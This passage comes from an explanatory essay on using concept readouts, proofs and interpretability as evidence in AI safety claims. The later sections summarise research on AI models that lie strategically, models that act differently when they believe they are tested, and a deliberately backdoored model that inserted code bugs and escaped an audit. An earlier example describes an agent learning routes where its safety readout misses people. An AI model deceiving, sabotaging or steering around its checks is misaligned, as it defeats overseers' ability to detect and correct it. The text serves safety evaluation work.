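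Suppose engineers test the readout in 300 independent situations with a person nearby, and it misses none. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 1%. One miss would have raised this bound to about 1.6%.

A miss rate of 1% is still high for an agent that meets many people. Over 100 independent encounters, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

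| Independent trials without a miss | Bound on the miss rate | Chance of a miss in 100 encounters, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

An accident can happen because the readout misses something, because the operator left a hazard out of ψ, or because the model of the warehouse lacks a transition. If the proof is otherwise correct, the chance of an accident is at most the sum of the chances of these failures, even if they are correlated. Suppose the operator accepts a 1% chance of an accident per year, assigns half of it to the readout and expects 100 encounters in that time. The miss rate then has to be below 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 trials without a miss to show. No similar test exists for the chance that everyone has forgotten a hazard, so the operator has to estimate it by judgement.

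### What correlated errors change

Correlation between test frames can make a test much weaker than it looks. If the 300 test frames come from ten recordings, and the readout tends to succeed or fail on a whole recording, the test may be only as informative as ten independent trials. Ten trials without a miss bound the miss rate at about 26%.

Correlation also causes misses to cluster. Suppose the readout is perfect except on one day in 100, when condensation covers the lens and it misses everyone. Its average miss rate is still 1%. On a day with 100 encounters, the chance of at least one miss is 1%, compared with 63% if misses were independent, but on a bad day the cart fails to detect all 100 people. A second readout wouldn't help on those days if condensation covered both cameras.

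The miss rate can also rise when the agent moves to a different place. If the readout misses everyone who is crouching, and 1% of people in the test were crouching, its measured miss rate is about 1%. In a repair bay where 20% of people crouch, it is about 20%. Training can push the agent towards such places. A cart rewarded for fast deliveries could learn to take aisles where the readout misses people more often, because it brakes less there.

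### Separating states with different futures

A vocabulary can give the same description to two states that are both harmless now but lead to different outcomes. Suppose the cart is moving at 3 metres per second towards a person 3 metres away, and "near" means within 2 metres. The cart is then "fast" and not "near", whatever the condition of its brakes. If good brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it stops after 0.9 metres and never comes near the person. If worn brakes slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, it is still moving at about 2.2 metres per second when it comes within 2 metres of the person.

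The resulting error depends on how the transitions are obtained. If a solver computes them, the group has a transition into "near and fast" because of the worn brakes, so the proof raises a false alarm by failing even for a fleet whose brakes are always good. If engineers instead estimate the transitions from recordings of well-maintained carts, the model lacks that transition and makes a cart with worn brakes look safe.

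The policy never leaves the inductive set I, so a proof can put any states outside I in the same group, even if some are safe and others are unsafe.

### Predicting what happens next

For claims about probability, the states in a group also need to have similar futures. A grouping is a bisimulation if the states in each group behave alike. For a fixed policy, this means that any two states s and s′ in the same group are either both harmful or both harmless, and that for every group B,

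P(next state is in B | s) = P(next state is in B | s′)

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes a more general version, in which states in a group must match for every action, including those the policy doesn't pick, and must also bring the same immediate rewards. With a bisimulation, the chance of harm calculated from the groups exactly equals the real chance, for runs of any length.

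Readable concepts will rarely meet this standard. Suppose the group "nobody near" includes aisles with side doors, where a worker comes out in 1 of every 100 time steps, and aisles without doors, where nobody does. If the cart spends half its recorded time in each, the model's estimate for the whole group is 1 in 200. If the warehouse then sends the cart only down aisles with doors, the real chance doubles to 1 in 100, but the model's estimate stays at 1 in 200.

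Approximate versions allow small differences. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes bisimulation metrics, which bound the discrepancies between transition probabilities and rewards. Even small discrepancies add up over a run. If the model's probability for any set of next groups can be off by up to η, its predicted chance of harm within T steps can be off by up to 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ. For η = 0.001 and 500 steps, that is 39 percentage points.

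A proof that harm never happens can manage without bisimulation, because an over-approximation would allow for a worker stepping out in every aisle.

### Which symbols a planner needs

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out the right vocabulary for deciding whether a robot can be certain of carrying out a plan, which is a sequence of skills such as picking up a key and opening a lock. Each symbol in this vocabulary is a predicate that names a set of states and comes with a test for whether a state belongs to the set.

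Each skill o has a set Iₒ of states in which the robot can start it. The image Im(X, o) is the set of states in which the robot might find itself after starting the skill somewhere in X. To check a plan from a start set Z, the planner proceeds as follows:

1. Check that Z lies inside the start set of the first skill.
2. Compute the image of Z under that skill.
3. Check that this image lies inside the start set of the next skill, and continue to the end of the plan.

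The robot can be certain of completing the plan exactly when every check succeeds. A vocabulary is therefore sufficient if it can express each skill's start set and be used to compute the images. Konidaris and colleagues argue that it is also necessary, because any correct test has to express the same conditions.

This explains why a vocabulary can be tiny even if the state space is huge. A robot that must fetch a key and open a lock needs only four symbols: "near the key", "next to the lock", "holding the key" and "lock open". The same four are enough for a small grid, a large grid or a real robot with cameras and joints, because the skills handle the details. But a skill's image can also be arbitrarily complicated, and if the skill sends every state to its own unrelated successor, the image has no short description. Sometimes engineers can simplify the skill. "Walk through the door you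 are facing" leads to many rooms, but splitting it into one skill per door gives each skill a simple result.

The theorem doesn't make these symbols adequate for safety. An image describes where a skill ends, not what happens on the way, so a plan that is certain to be completed can still involve the robot's arm hitting someone. For each skill, a safety check would also need a symbol for the states from which the robot can complete the skill without passing through a harmful state. The start sets and images may not be enough to express that symbol.

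### Choosing concepts by the decisions they affect

Raman and colleagues select at most k concepts from a list of candidates, each true or false of a given state. The agent's policy sees only the selected concepts. A concept is decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

To measure this, they use Q(s, a), the total reward, discounted by a factor γ, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy, usually the optimal one. The distance between two states is the largest difference over all actions:

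D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states that the concepts fail to separate. Raman and colleagues apply a 2016 theorem by Abel and colleagues on approximate state abstraction, which limits how much reward the agent loses by seeing only the concepts:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The limit is often loose. With γ = 0.99, it is 20,000ε. If the agent can earn at most 1 per step, its total reward is at most 100, so the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.005.

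Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), looks for the k concepts that minimise the sum of D(s, s′) over all pairs it leaves unseparated. Two further constraints apply:

- a pair counts as separated only if every pair with a greater distance is separated too;
- the concepts must separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the policy takes different actions.

Raman and colleagues prove that when ρ = 0, the result has the smallest possible abstraction error for k concepts. If the Q-values are wrong by up to δ, this error rises by at most 4δ.

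The experiments set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the constraint on the order of pairs because it was too strict in practice, so the optimality theorem doesn't apply to the version tested. This could matter a lot for safety, because without the constraint many small differences in reward can outweigh one catastrophic difference. Suppose one concept separates a single pair at distance 100, and another separates 200 pairs at distance 1. If only one can be chosen, minimising the sum favours the second, which leaves a total distance of 100 instead of 200. The constraint would have favoured the first.

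### How well the selected concepts work

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on five tasks, using a quarter of the candidate concepts, and compared it with three simpler selection methods. With exact concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in pole balancing, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world and 5% in the video game Boxing, but DRS did poorly in Pong. With learned readouts, DRS or a variant that accounts for readout errors was best or close to best in all four tasks tested.

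Good concepts also needed accurate readouts. In the pole task, readouts with 85% accuracy limited the score to 43 out of 100, compared with 77 for three concepts read with 95% accuracy.

Raman and colleagues also show why the error budget depends on correlation. If errors are independent, a concept with 95% accuracy still has a 90.5% chance of separating two states that it should separate (0.95² + 0.05², because two errors cancel out). But if errors can fall in the worst places, one wrong value in a single state is enough to make the two states that differ most indistinguishable, however accurate the readouts are elsewhere. They prove that no choice of concepts can prevent this.

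### Why decision relevance is not safety relevance

DRS searches for concepts that help an agent earn rewards, and a safety claim may need others. In the grid world, it selected on average three of the four concepts about the agent's direction but none about obstacles to its right or below it. A claim about collisions would probably need those obstacle concepts, even though the agent could evidently do well without them.

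States can have equal value and different hazards even if the reward includes a penalty for accidents. Suppose that a delivery in one state brings a reward of 10 without risk, and a delivery in another brings 11 but has a 1% chance of a collision with a penalty of 100. Both have an expected value of 10. If the values also match for every other action, the distance between the states is zero and DRS does not need to separate them.

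Judging relevance by the optimal policy can also hide a fault in the policy being verified. An optimal cart brakes for both a worker in a safety vest and a visitor without one, so the two states have the same Q-values and "wearing a vest" counts as irrelevant. But if the real cart brakes only for people in vests, that concept distinguishes the safe state from the dangerous one.

Replacing the expected reward with the probability that the real policy causes harm after taking action a in state s would partly fix both problems. Two states would then be far apart if one was much more dangerous than the other. But computing this probability for every state and action would mean solving the verification problem itself, and estimates from recorded runs will be poor for rare accidents. DRS also takes its states from runs of a trained policy, and a competent policy may rarely enter the states that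 matter most for safety. In Pong, 200,000 steps produced only 1,951 distinct combinations of concept values.

Rough estimates would still be useful for choosing proof predicates when a solver tests the real network, because a poor choice would then cause only a false alarm.

### Keeping concepts valid after retraining

Retraining an agent can invalidate a vocabulary. If a readout uses the agent's activations, the same formula may measure something else once the weights change. A readout that works from the camera image and has its own fixed weights avoids this problem. But retraining may also change how the agent behaves in familiar states or lead it into new ones, and a fixed readout doesn't help with either.

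Delgrange illustrates the problem of new states with a delivery agent in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, the agent discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its model of the world predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Even if the concept "forklift ahead" were perfectly accurate, the prediction would still be wrong, because the model has almost no data from the shortcut.

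Delgrange proposes that the agent keep updating its estimate of the model's error as it learns, and that the verifier treat rarely visited routes as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda, not a tested system. A more cautious practice is to treat every retrained agent as a new one. If a solver proved the original claim, it has to run again on the new weights. If the claim relied on 300 test cases, engineers have to repeat them and add cases from any places the agent has started to visit.

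### What three kinds of claim require

The same weakness in a vocabulary can ruin one claim and leave another almost untouched.

| Criterion | "This never happens" | "This happens rarely" | "This alarm will fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the hazard | Every harmful state | All but a small share of the risk | Every hazard the alarm is meant to catch |
| Missed cases | None in the scope | Few in the states the agent visits | Few at the chosen threshold, and early enough to act |
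| Separating states | Enough for the proof to succeed | Enough to keep very different risks apart | Enough to keep false alarms acceptable |
| Predicting what comes next | The model includes every possible transition | The model's probabilities are close to the real ones | Needed only if the alarm predicts harm |
| After retraining | Repeat the proof | Estimate the risk again | Retest the readout and threshold |

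When a safety claim says an agent "never" does something, the hardest requirement is usually that its predicates have no misses, meaning that they detect every case they describe. No number of successful tests can establish a miss rate of zero, so a literal "never" needs predicates that are exact by definition. "The agent called the payment tool" can be exact if the software records every call. "A person is near" can't be exact when it is read from a camera, so any claim about people that relies on it can only be probabilistic.

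To show that an agent rarely fails, engineers can test it without using any concepts, since 300 safe, independent runs bound its failure rate at 1%. A vocabulary of concepts is worth the trouble if its readouts take much less work to test than the agent does, for example because engineers can use stored photographs of people instead of staging encounters with a moving cart.

An alarm places the fewest demands on a model, but an alarm that always sounds never misses anything, so its safety claim is useful only if it also limits false alarms. GAVEL, for instance, had a much lower false alarm rate on constructed conversations than on ordinary ones. The alarm must also sound before the harm, because a readout that recognises a collision only as it happens cannot help prevent it, even if it is perfectly accurate.

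### Interpretability evidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats interpretability analysis and formal verification as one type of evidence, which it rates as strong support for arguments about why a system behaves as it does. It also evaluates evidence on independence, recency, reproducibility, representativeness and coverage. To meet the recency and coverage criteria, a concept vocabulary must be tested after the system's last retraining and across the whole scope of the claim.

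*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the hope that interpretability could justify a claim that a model will stay safe even in unfamiliar situations. But a safety case based on understanding the model would need high confidence, and the paper describes interpretability as "very far" from providing it. The paper suggests that reliably detecting concepts related to deception may be enough for some purposes, though such detection would serve more as a warning than as proof of safety.

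The AI company Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its models will act against the company's interests or undermine its safety work. Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that had no formal role in its safety policy. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 included several person-weeks of interpretability work. Anthropic thought this work would probably have revealed harmful goals that were active in many kinds of situation, but not goals that were inactive in the situations studied. It concluded that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to judge the models on that basis alone, and relied on a combination of evidence about training, capabilities and behaviour.

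Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that used a concept directly. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and looked for changes in its behaviour. The suppression made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic counts the result as some evidence of safety but acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. In error-budget terms, nobody has measured the method's miss rate.

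The same report describes an audit of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour because its scope didn't include the conditions that triggered the bugs, but Anthropic's monitoring of the model's actions caught it. Audits in three earlier exercises had found misaligned models, though in one exercise they missed three of ten. Anthropic also notes that models that rarely misbehave can help supervise others if their failures are independent. A second "near" readout has to meet the same condition.

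*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, likewise discusses how evidence about a model's internals can be combined with tests of its behaviour. All of these assessments use concepts as one source of evidence among several, which suits a claim that harm is unlikely, but none uses them as the vocabulary of a proof.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the people who approve a system understand the argument for its safety. It accepts that every such argument uses simplifications that are strictly false, but requires someone to show that each is "true enough" for the decision. In a trial with a fictional company whose robots work alongside people, searching for these simplifications was among the most valuable additions to current practice.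 The concept "near" is a simplification of this kind. If it misses 1% of cases, it may be true enough for a warning light but not for an unsupervised cart.

Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They designed tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. Such tests would suit claim predicates well. For example, a safety officer who approves the sentence "the cart is never near and fast" should be able to predict whether the proof covers a crouching person, a slow cart and a person reflected in a mirror.

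### Hazards that people cannot name

A vocabulary contains only concepts that somebody has thought of or recognised, so it may lack a word for the hazard that matters most. A capable agent could cause harm in a way that fits none of those concepts.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game to elicit strategic lying from 38 language models. Sparse-autoencoder features automatically labelled as related to deception failed tests of whether they activated when they should and whether they could steer the model. Unlabelled activations, taken together, did help distinguish compliant behaviour in a separate insider-trading scenario, so the information was present but the labelled features didn't capture it. This evidence supports only part of the objection, since "deception" is an ordinary word and the failure may lie in the labels or the autoencoders.

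Anthropic says in a footnote that even with perfect interpretability, it may be difficult to decide whether a piece of reasoning counts as misaligned, because the answer can depend on how the reasoning would carry over to other situations. A better readout wouldn't resolve this, because people would first have to agree on what it should measure.

An unnamed readout can still trigger an alarm or serve as a predicate in a proof, but nobody can meaningfully approve a safety claim such as "feature 4,102 never exceeds 0.7". People can often state the claim in terms of outcomes instead of the agent's reasoning. For example, "No money leaves the account without the owner's approval" applies whether the cause is theft, error or a motive that nobody has a word for.

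A safety claim can also specify what an agent is allowed to do and count everything else as a violation. An agent might have permission only to edit files in one project folder and run the project's tests. Sending an email would then break the rule even if nobody had imagined why the agent might send one. This works best for narrow jobs, because a long list of permitted actions is hard to write and a short one makes the agent less useful. It also doesn't rule out harm done through permitted actions, such as adding a subtle security flaw to a file the agent is supposed to edit.
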